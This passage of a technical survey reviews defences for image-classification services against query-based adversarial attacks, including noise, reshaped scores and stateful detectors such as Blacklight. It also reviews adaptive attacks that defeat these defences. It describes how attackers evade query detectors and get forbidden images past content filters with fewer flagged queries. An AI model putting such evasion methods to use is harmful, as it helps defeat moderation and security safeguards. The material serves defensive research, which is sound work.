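Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proposed that the service add fresh noise to every picture it receives, so that it returns

f(x + νv)

where each entry of v comes from a standard normal distribution and ν sets the strength. At ν = 0.02, the noise changes each number by about five brightness levels.

Noise this weak can still hide the effect of a small step. In the linear model, a random step of length 0.2 moves a 224 × 224 picture about 0.0004 towards the boundary. The service's noise typically moves it 0.02 towards or away from the boundary, by a different amount at every query, so the attacker's comparison is right only about 50.6% of the time. The noise affects Square Attack less because its large early squares move the margin much further.

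The experiments fit this. With noise of ν = 0.02, SimBA's failure rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but Square Attack's only from zero to 10.1%. The noise lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 74.9% to 73.0%. On CIFAR-10, a similar defence lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

Qin and colleagues also proved that the chance of a wrong decision is at most

2Lν√d / |h|

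where L is the steepest slope the margin can have and h is the true change in the margin. A defender can't rely on this, since it is an upper limit on how well the defence works. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, point out that a lower limit was needed. The formula does show what matters, though, which is the size of the noise relative to the size of the attacker's step.

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same picture several times and averaging the answers, but n repeats shrink it only by a factor of √n. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. SimBA's failure rate on ImageNet fell only from 89.1% to 86.9%. By the linear estimate, SimBA would need thousands of repeats per step.

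The service can also add the noise to its output. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analysed the simplest version, in which the service returns F(x) + v, with v drawn from a normal distribution. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, added noise to the logits only when the classifier's confidence was low, because attackers need pictures near the boundary, where confidence is low. For ImageNet networks, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 whenever the confidence was below 0.3. They reported that attacks almost never succeeded and that accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

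Later tests were much less favourable. Javeri and colleagues used noise ten times as strong, and Square Attack still fooled a ResNet-50 on 83.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries. They describe no confidence threshold, so they may have tested a different version. Even with the threshold, an attacker can cross the boundary without triggering the noise when only two classes compete, because the label then changes at a confidence of 0.5.

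### Reshaped scores

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced noise with a fixed rule. Their defence, AAA, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each:

centre = (margin/τ, rounded down, + ½) × τ

displayed margin = centre − α × (margin − centre)

The defence used τ = 6 logits and α = 1. A true margin of 5 lies in the interval from 0 to 6, whose centre is 3, so the service displays 1. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 4, the displayed margin rises to 2 and the attacker rejects the step. The displayed margin stays positive as long as the true one does, so the label never changes.

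The service then adjusts its logits until they produce the displayed margin and bring the top probability close to a calibrated value. A well-calibrated classifier is right about, for example, 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, AAA lowered this error from 3.5% to 2.5% and left accuracy unchanged at about 95%. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the network still classified 80.6% of pictures correctly with the defence, compared with 0.1% without it.

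This linear version has an obvious flaw, which is that an attacker who knows the rule can look for rising scores instead. When Chen and colleagues tried that, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, with

displayed margin = margin − ατ × sin(2π(margin − centre)/τ)

and α = 0.7. The display now moves the wrong way over about 43% of each interval and the right way over the rest. Reversing the search lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.4%.

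That test didn't include an attacker who changes direction more than once. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested one who tries the opposite direction whenever progress stalls. Switching this way raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%, with an average of 2,946 queries. Fu and colleagues independently found the same weakness.

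### Randomly scaled logits

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed their own defence in July 2026. For each query, the service draws a random positive number m and multiplies all the logits by it:

z′ = m × z

This preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same, but it changes the ratio between two class probabilities from p/q to (p/q)^m. For example, if there are two classes and the correct one has a probability of 0.70, the service displays 0.60 when m is 0.5 and 0.99 when m is 5. The difference between these two displayed probabilities is far larger than the effect of any small step.

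When m was drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate within 10,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 59.9%. With a range from 0.5 to 1,000, it fell to 43.1%.

The wider range achieves this by removing nearly all the information in the scores, so the service returns little more than the label. About 99% of the draws are above 10, and at m = 10, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 become more than 0.9999 and almost zero. The calibration error is also almost the same as if the service always claimed to be 100% certain. Such a service would have an error of 4.47%, because the network is right on 95.53% of the test pictures. Dashtbani and colleagues measured 4.48% for the wider range, 4.01% for the narrower one and 2.68% without a defence.

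Averaging works here too, but it requires many more queries. For the narrower range, the success rate was 40% with single answers, 55% with averages of ten and 74% with averages of 100. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who repeats queries enough times could remove the effect of the randomness.

### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues looked for a fixed rule that would mislead an attacker in both directions. In their Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, each interval of length τ has two branches. If the true margin lies a distance u above the start of its interval, the service displays one of these:

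upper branch: start + hτ + (1 − h) × u

lower branch: start + hτ − h × u

On the upper branch, a lower true margin looks lower, and on the lower branch it looks higher. The branches alternate in narrow strips, so the attacker can't tell which one a score comes from. With τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 logits wide, a search might go like this:

| True margin | Branch | Displayed margin | Attacker's decision |
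|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | upper | 4.67 | starting point |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 | keeps the step |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 | rejects it |
| 3.8 | lower | 0.66 | rejects it |

The attacker is now stuck. Every true margin between 0 and 4 has a displayed margin of at least 0.60, so a step that lowers the true margin would look like progress only if it crossed the decision boundary in a single jump. A step that raises the true margin to 5.9 would also look like progress, because the displayed margin there is 0.03.

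Altering the scores makes the displayed confidence unreliable for honest users. In a two-class problem, the service would display probabilities of 99% and 65% for the first two pictures in the table, although the classifier is about 98% sure of both. Fu and colleagues prove that the displayed margin never differs from the true one by more than τ, but a τ of 6 logits still allows a large difference.

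Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the attacker's success for a version that picks the branch at random, choosing the upper one with probability p. If no step changes the true margin by more than c, and the margin starts at τ or higher, an ordinary random search succeeds with probability at most p^k, even with unlimited queries, where k is (τ − c)/c rounded down. For p = ½, c = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit is about 0.05%. In practice, ordinary Square Attack fooled a defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of ImageNet pictures within 2,500 queries. The assumptions often fail because the attack's opening stripes and large squares can change the margin by much more than 0.5, and some pictures start with a margin below 6. Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version over the random one because an attacker could identify random branches by repeating queries.

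They tested each defence against ordinary Square Attack and three adaptive attacks, which were designed with knowledge of the defence. The table shows how many of the pictures that the WideResNet-50 initially classified correctly were still classified correctly after 2,500 queries, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on the changes to each picture.

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging of the four attacks |
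|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The Dashed Line Defense performs best, but the last figure, 60.9%, probably overstates its protection. The attack that produced it sometimes accepts steps that look harmful, which helps it escape traps but makes it inefficient. That attack left 58.1% of pictures correctly classified even when the same network had no defence, so the defence made hardly any difference, and most of the 60.9% is due to the attack's weakness. The gap was also small on the other two networks, at 3.4 and 4.8 percentage points. A more efficient attack that can escape the traps might reduce accuracy much further.

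### The Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and the Dashed Line Defense reshape the margin without considering how it depends on the picture. Javeri and colleagues, in October 2026, tried to change the direction that the attacker infers from the scores. Let f be the true gap between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the gap that the service displays. The service chooses the displayed probabilities ỹ to

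minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to |ỹ₁ − y₁| + |ỹ₂ − y₂| + … ≤ ξ

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the true probabilities. The dot product is most negative when the displayed gap rises wherever the true gap falls. The limit ξ was 0.5, so the service could move a quarter of the total probability from one class to another.

The problem is circular, because the gradient of the displayed gap depends on scores the service hasn't chosen yet. Javeri and colleagues approximate it as follows:

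1. Compute the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the picture. This requires the network's weights.
2. Assume that the altered logits would respond to the picture in the same way as the true ones.
3. Compute g, which lists how strongly the true gap depends on each logit, and set −JᵀJg as the ideal dependence for the displayed gap.
4. Search for probabilities whose dependence on the logits points as nearly as possible in that direction, within the limit ξ.
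5. Rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If the top label has changed, swap the two values to restore it.

For ImageNet, the service saves time by adjusting only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. The procedure makes classifying a picture take about 15% longer.

Under this approximation, the service can't simply reverse the slope. As with the true gap, raising the top class's logit always widens the displayed gap, and raising any other logit narrows it. The service can only change how much each class affects the displayed gap. This may be why the average angle between the true and displayed gradients stayed below 90° on all ten ImageNet pictures that Javeri and colleagues examined. The averages ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°.

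### How often does the attacker choose wrongly?

Javeri and colleagues prove that if the angle between the two gradients is θ radians, the chance of a wrong decision is at least θ/π for very small random steps. Only the part of a step that lies in the plane of the two gradients matters, and it is equally likely to point in any direction in that plane. The step changes the true and displayed gaps in opposite directions if this part falls in either of two wedges, each θ wide. If θ is 50°, the wedges cover 100° of the 360°, so about 28% of decisions are wrong.

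For larger steps, the theorem subtracts a correction for curvature. With the maximum curvature of 74 that *Revisiting DeepFool* reports for a CIFAR-10 network, the correction for a step of length 0.2 is more than 300, while θ/π is at most 1. The steps would have to be over a thousand times shorter for the theorem to guarantee anything at 50°. The 28% figure is therefore only an estimate, though it may still be roughly right because average curvature is much lower than the maximum.

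A search that gets 28% of its decisions wrong still makes progress. The errors fall mostly on steps nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, which hardly affect the true gap. In the linear model, the search moves towards the boundary at cos θ times its normal speed, so it eventually reaches the boundary at any angle below 90°. At 50° the speed is 64% of normal, compared with 44% if the same share of errors fell on random steps. The attacker then needs 1/cos θ = 1.6 times as many steps of the same size. Keeping the final perturbation as short as before takes 1/cos² θ = 2.4 times as many steps.

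### Does the angle explain the results?

The measured effect is far larger than that. Within 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On an ImageNet ViT-B/16, the rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%.

Without the defence, the successful attacks on the ResNet-18 took 112 queries on average. If every attack needed 2.4 times as many, only those that originally took more than about 410 queries would exceed the budget. Since the average was 112, at most 27% of the successful attacks could have taken that many, so the success rate should have stayed above 72%. The assumed angle of 50° is also larger than the average measured for this network, which was only about 25° to 28° over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 pictures.

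The successes also came sooner, after 11 queries on average, whereas they should have come later if the defence only slowed the search. The attack seems either to succeed almost at once or to stall, possibly because the displayed gap differs from the true gap by an amount that varies from query to query. The attacker would then eventually get a misleadingly low score and reject everything after it, as in the traps of the Dashed Line Defense. On the ViT-B/16, however, the successes took 257 queries on average, so the attack did keep advancing on some pictures.

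AAA is further evidence that the angle isn't the most important factor. Javeri and colleagues measured an average angle of only 8° to 10° for AAA on the same ten CIFAR-10 pictures, yet AAA cut Square Attack's success rate on the ResNet-18 to 43.4%.

### Comparison with other defences

The next table shows how often several attacks succeeded against AAA-sine and the Gradient Confusion Defense in tests by Javeri and colleagues. Lower rates are better for the defender.

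| Network | Attack, up to 1,000 queries | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits-TD, ℓ∞ | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits-TD, ℓ∞ | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 23.6% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Bandits-TD, ℓ∞ | 22.3% | 21.9% |
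| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack, ℓ2 | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 15.1% | 21.4% |

The Gradient Confusion Defense has a clear lead on CIFAR-10 and a small one in these ResNet-50 tests, but AAA-sine did better in three of the four tests on the vision transformer. AAA-sine also did best against the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack on the ResNet-50, holding the attack's success rate to 47.1%. Random Logit Scaling did best in two tests, with success rates of 25.1% for Bandits-TD on the ResNet-18 and 10.3% for the ℓ2 version of Square Attack on the ViT-B/16.

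The Gradient Confusion Defense preserves every label but distorts the scores the most. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes to a picture's probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because the service rescales the probabilities afterwards. The Gradient Confusion Defense also changed every picture's scores by at least 0.07, while the other defences left some pictures' scores almost unchanged.

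### Attackers who adapt

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16, again with 1,000 ImageNet images. One averages the answers to repeated queries, and the other re-tests the opposite direction when progress stalls.

| Defence | Averaging | Re-testing | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
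| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Random scaling is weakest against averaging, and AAA's fixed waves are weakest against re-testing. Neither method works well against the Gradient Confusion Defense. It is deterministic, so repeating a query returns the same answer and wastes part of the attacker's budget.

Both adaptive attacks did worse against this defence than ordinary Square Attack with an ℓ∞ limit, which succeeded on 33.8% of pictures. That figure is a fairer measure of the defence's worst case so far, and it shrinks the lead over Random Logit Scaling to about two percentage points. More importantly, nobody in these tests designed an attack around how the defence works. AAA-sine also looked safe against adaptive attacks in 2022, when Chen and colleagues had tried only two simple ones.

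### What more queries would do

A budget of 1,000 queries is small, but a larger one helps little if the attacker doesn't adapt. When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the budget from 1,000 to 10,000, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 46.2% against AAA-sine and from 51.3% to 56.4% against the narrower version of their own defence. It rose more against weak input noise, from 76.1% to 86.4%. They interpret the small increase for their defence as a sign of real robustness.

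A low success rate could equally mean that the attack was stuck. With AAA-sine, for example, the success rate hardly changed when the attacker had ten times the query budget, but it rose above 80% once the attacker also re-tested directions. Those successes took nearly 3,000 queries on average, so a test that stopped at 1,000 would have missed many of them. All the results for the Gradient Confusion Defense come from tests that stopped at 1,000 queries.

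### Attackers who ignore the scores

An attacker can also ignore the altered scores and use only the labels. AAA, Random Logit Scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and the Gradient Confusion Defense all preserve the predicted label of every picture, so they don't move the decision boundary. A label-only attack therefore gets the same labels as it would from the undefended network and needs as many queries. Chen, Dashtbani, Fu and their colleagues acknowledge that their defences don't cover such attacks.

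In 2022, Chen and colleagues could argue that label-only attacks hardly mattered, because they needed thousands of queries while score-based attacks needed only dozens. That argument no longer holds for attacks that seek any wrong label. Within 1,000 queries, the label-only DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of pictures. With the same budget and ℓ∞ limit, the score-based Square Attack succeeded on only 47.1% when AAA-sine altered the scores of a ResNet-50. An attacker who suspects that the scores are false would therefore do better to use a label-only attack.

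A defence that preserves every label therefore can't protect a service better than hiding the scores would, and hiding them only about triples the number of queries an attack needs. These defences do let a service give honest users some indication of confidence without helping attackers much more than a bare label would. They are more useful against an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, because label-only attacks are still slow at that. In a targeted test on CIFAR-10, AAA's linear version kept accuracy at 91.6% after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 2.8% without a defence, although the attack wasn't adapted to the defence.

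Noise on the input is different because it can change the label. Label-only attackers work close to the decision boundary, where even weak noise makes the label unpredictable, so they too have to repeat their queries. The same noise sometimes produces a wrong label for honest users whose pictures are close to the boundary.

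## Can a service detect the attack from its queries?

A random search submits hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which few honest users do. The pixel version of SimBA changes at most two of a picture's 150,528 numbers from one query to the next. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that successive queries in several attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than two random photographs.

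A service that keeps a record of earlier queries can look for this pattern. Researchers call this stateful detection, and it can work whether the service returns scores or only labels.

### The first detector

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and tested it on CIFAR-10. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account. A small neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, and it is trained to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service bans the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger it if sent in random order.

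The Boundary Attack still succeeded on every picture when aiming for a chosen label. But it triggered the detector an average of 288 times per picture, so an attacker would need about 288 accounts for each one. The attack took 14,720 queries, or about one detection every 51 queries, which is nearly the fastest rate possible for a detector that waits for 50 neighbours.

An attack that needs few queries therefore needs few accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues ran Square Attack against this detector in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures with an average of two accounts.

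### Blacklight step by step

Blacklight compares each picture with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. To make this fast, it reduces every picture to a short fingerprint. For a 224 × 224 picture, it works like this:

1. Round every colour value to a coarse scale with steps of 50 brightness levels, which removes many tiny changes.
2. Write the picture as one row of 150,528 numbers and take every run of 50 neighbouring numbers. This gives 150,479 overlapping runs.
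3. Combine each run with a secret random value and apply a one-way hash function, which turns it into a 32-byte code. Changing one number in the run produces a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the run.
4. Sort the codes and keep the top 50. These are the fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with all the stored ones. If more than 25 codes match those of any single earlier picture, reject the query.
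6. About once a day, delete the stored fingerprints and choose a new secret value.

A step of random search leaves nearly all of the fingerprint's 50 codes unchanged, while unrelated photographs share almost none. When SimBA changes one number, it affects only 50 of the 150,479 runs, so usually all the codes stay the same. One of Square Attack's first squares, 50 pixels wide, affects at most 7% of the runs, so about 47 codes should stay the same.

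Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image datasets against five attacks, which didn't include SimBA or Square Attack. It detected every attack. On ImageNet it flagged 94.9% to 99.9% of the individual queries. It detected most attacks within 2 to 7 queries on average, but took 48 for the Boundary Attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures triggered false alarms. Each fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million need 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 150 gigabytes for the uncompressed pictures.

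The daily deletion lets a patient attacker avoid detection by spreading queries over many days. Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest of their attacks on CIFAR-10 would need 1,092 deletions, or about three years, because it could make only about one useful query per day. The delay protects less against attacks that need fewer queries. At the same rate, Square Attack's median of 11 queries on an ordinary ResNet-50 would take less than two weeks.

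### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues also tried attackers who rotated or shifted their queries or added noise to them, and Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. Feng and colleagues then tested a stronger kind of attacker. They observed that each rejection reveals something about how similar queries must be for the detector to reject them, and adapted six attacks to use this information.

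Before the change, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% against Blacklight. Afterwards, Square Attack succeeded on 93% of CIFAR-10 images and 84% of ImageNet images, using an average of 218 and 173 queries respectively. On every dataset, at least one adapted attack had a success rate of at least 99% against Blacklight, and the same was true of PIHA, a similar detector.

Stricter matching didn't stop the attacks. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues changed Blacklight's threshold so that false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When the researchers combined Blacklight with PIHA, Square Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures.

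A service could try to hide its detections by returning random labels instead of rejecting queries. But Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker who sends the same unaltered picture twice may get a wrong label, which might reveal the detection. An honest user who triggers a false alarm would also get a wrong answer without knowing it.

Some attacks get past Blacklight without this kind of adaptation. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that Blacklight never detected their label-only DPAttack, although it detected rival attacks in 95% to 100% of cases.

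### Newer detectors

The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a whole series of queries instead of one pair at a time. It links each new picture to the most similar earlier one. An attack tends to produce a cluster of trial pictures, then another cluster a little further on, while pictures from honest users form no such pattern. The detector uses summary statistics and a small neural network to distinguish attacks from honest use.

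They tested it against the adapted attacks from 2023. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded.

| Adapted attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Linked queries, CIFAR-10 | Linked queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 93% | 84% | 20% | 0% |
| SurFree | 81% | 93% | 6% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
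| QEBA | 98% | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Gradient estimation (NES) | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Over four sets of pictures, attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight, and only 0.04% of honest queries caused false alarms. The detector needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, though, and Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute Square Attack's 20% success rate to pictures on which it succeeds within ten queries. This makes its 0% on ImageNet surprising, because ordinary Square Attack often needs very few queries there too. The adapted attacks also respond only to rejections in general, and the test included no attack designed to disguise the links between queries.

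*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, from June 2026, adds a check on the scores. The detector first looks for a series of similar pictures, then tests whether the score of the original class depends on the scores just before it. In an attack it should, because each query builds on earlier answers. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method detected all 100 attack sequences of 50 queries each, including those from SimBA and Square Attack.

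The adaptive test of this detector is much weaker. The adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never got past its first stage. But in the same test they also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had measured 82% and 98%, so the attacks were probably not working properly. The test also didn't include an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores.

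### The price of an attack

Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 image queries in 2019, and in 2023 Feng and colleagues put the usual range at $1 to $1.50 for Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. At $1.50 per 1,000, SimBA's average of 1,665 queries on ImageNet costs $2.50, and Square Attack's average of 73 on a ResNet-50 costs 11 cents. Getting past a detector added less than a dollar in many cases and about $18 in the most expensive one.

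Rate limits don't help much. Google allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, so an attacker could send 1,000 queries in about 33 seconds. A limit low enough to stop a random search would also stop many businesses from using the service.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner argued that detection could make attacks expensive even if the attacker is never caught. If the service remembers each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to send 10,000 unrelated pictures to clear the history whenever the next query would trigger the detector. Their most effective attack triggered 97 detections, so avoiding them all would take about 970,000 queries and raise the cost from about $20 to $1,500. An attack as quick as Square Attack might need to clear the history only once, which would cost $15.

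### When some queries cost more than others

The price per query is not always the main cost. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter risks a suspension each time the filter flags the picture as harmful. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

total queries × ordinary cost + flagged queries × cost of being flagged

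One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photos to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

They redesigned several label-only attacks to replace flagged queries with harmless-looking ones, and tested them on an ImageNet ResNet-50. A query counted as flagged if it still received the picture's original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 norm of 10, or an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 for RayS. The totals for the redesigned attacks are calculated from the reported ratios.

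| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-attack | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Opt-attack, redesigned | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 |
| RayS, redesigned | about 390 | 103 |

Opt-attack uses the most queries of the original ℓ2 attacks, and its redesigned version uses far more. But the redesigned version has fewer queries flagged than HopSkipJump, so it becomes cheaper than HopSkipJump overall once a flagged query costs about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary one, which is within the estimated range. The redesigned RayS needs so few extra queries that it is cheaper than the original RayS in almost any setting where flags matter.

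Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of indecent images. The detector flagged 172 of the 225 queries RayS needed, and 79 of the 311 the redesigned version needed. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, an attacker would need 25 accounts with RayS and 12 with the redesigned version.

They didn't test SimBA or Square Attack, but counting flagged queries puts both at a disadvantage. Each starts from the forbidden picture and stops at the first wrong label, so the filter would flag nearly every query. SimBA's median would then be about 944 flagged queries, close to HopSkipJump's 953, though HopSkipJump was allowed a larger perturbation. Square Attack might still need only a couple of accounts on an easy target if the filter reveals its scores.

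### Attacks that leave no trace

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute network may submit only the finished image, so the service has no series of similar queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and tried them on another. The second network's error rate rose from 7.8% to 73.8%. Both networks were trained on the same images, which made the attack easier. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining detection with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples.

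Detection also can't stop an attacker who will accept an error on any picture. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about one ordinary picture in 13 wrong, so this attacker can submit unrelated pictures until one is misclassified.

### Honest users with similar pictures

The low false-alarm rates for Blacklight were measured on collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but a security camera sends nearly the same picture all day. When the 2026 study tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera stills, Blacklight raised a false alarm on all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and on 96 with its ImageNet settings. After tuning, it raised no false alarms but recognised only 53 and 41 of the 100 attack sequences, respectively.

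The detector that also checks the scores raised no false alarms on these stills, but that result depends on the scores of ordinary pictures having no trend. In some video, the scores may drift much as they do during an attack, for example as daylight fades or a car slowly approaches the camera.

Blacklight compares pictures across all accounts, so if two people upload the same news photograph on the same day, the fingerprints match exactly and Blacklight rejects the second one. Li, Shan and colleagues prefer rejecting single queries to banning accounts, partly because a false alarm then does less harm. But for a user who depends on a continuous video feed, having nearly every frame rejected is as bad as a ban.

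## Can the classifier itself be made robust, and how would we know?

Most defences that hide or alter scores, or monitor queries, leave the decision boundary where it is. A robust classifier has its boundary farther from the pictures, so attacks get harder whatever the attacker can see. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real pictures of a class occupy a much smaller region than the inevitability theorems assume, so the theorems don't rule out such a classifier.

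It is hard to tell whether a classifier is robust. An attack can fail because the decision boundary is far from the input, or because the defence makes a nearby boundary harder to find. Weak tests don't distinguish these cases, and many defences that looked robust when they were published had only made the boundary harder to find.

### Adversarial training

The most successful way to move the boundary is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

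minimise over θ: the average over training pictures of [ the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The inner problem is to find the perturbation of each picture that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even on those perturbed pictures.

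Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate it with a short white-box attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a standard recipe for CIFAR-10:

1. Add a small random perturbation to a training picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Clip the total change to 8/255. Do this ten times.
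3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked picture, while also keeping it low on the original.

A network can do well on this training by moving the boundary more than 8/255 away from the picture, or by developing gradients that fail to guide the ten-step attack across the boundary. Only moving the boundary protects the network against other attacks.

### Does a more distant boundary slow random search?

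Adversarial training should increase the number of queries an attack needs. In the linear model, that number grows in proportion to the minimal distance r* at a fixed step size, and in proportion to r*² if the perturbation must stay as short as before. By the lowest median estimates of r* for a ResNet-50, adversarial training therefore multiplies the queries by about nine at a fixed step size.

Random search does much worse on robust networks. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of pictures for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, using 652 queries on average. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it with the same limit on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. After 5,000 queries, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 46.8%, so the attack succeeded on only about a quarter of the pictures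 the network had originally classified correctly.

The detailed results suggest that the slow-down isn't proportional. Tariolle and Yger attacked 50 pictures on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For all but nine or ten, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the difficulty of the pictures was spread much more evenly.

A limit on the perturbation would produce this pattern. If the nearest boundary lies beyond the limit, the attack will fail however many queries it makes, and the pictures that remain vulnerable may be ones that were always close to a boundary. The average over successful attacks can then stay low even though the network has become much harder to fool.

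Andriushchenko and colleagues saw something similar on an adversarially trained MNIST network. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, Square Attack left 87% of the digits correctly classified, but its successful attacks took a median of only 52 queries. With an ℓ2 limit of 2, it left just 16% correctly classified, and the median rose to 742. None of these experiments properly tested the linear prediction, which would require attacking the same pictures on an ordinary and a robust version of one network, with no limit on length, and comparing the query counts with r*.

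### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides useful gradients without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs. It can happen by accident. If a network is extremely confident, the probability it assigns to the correct class is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the usual training loss to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.

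Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unmodified images. A gradient attack on the usual loss only lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, so the network appeared highly robust. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, restored the gradient. Accuracy fell to 41.2% under a gradient attack whose loss ignores the scale of the logits, and to 48.0% under Square Attack, which uses no gradient.

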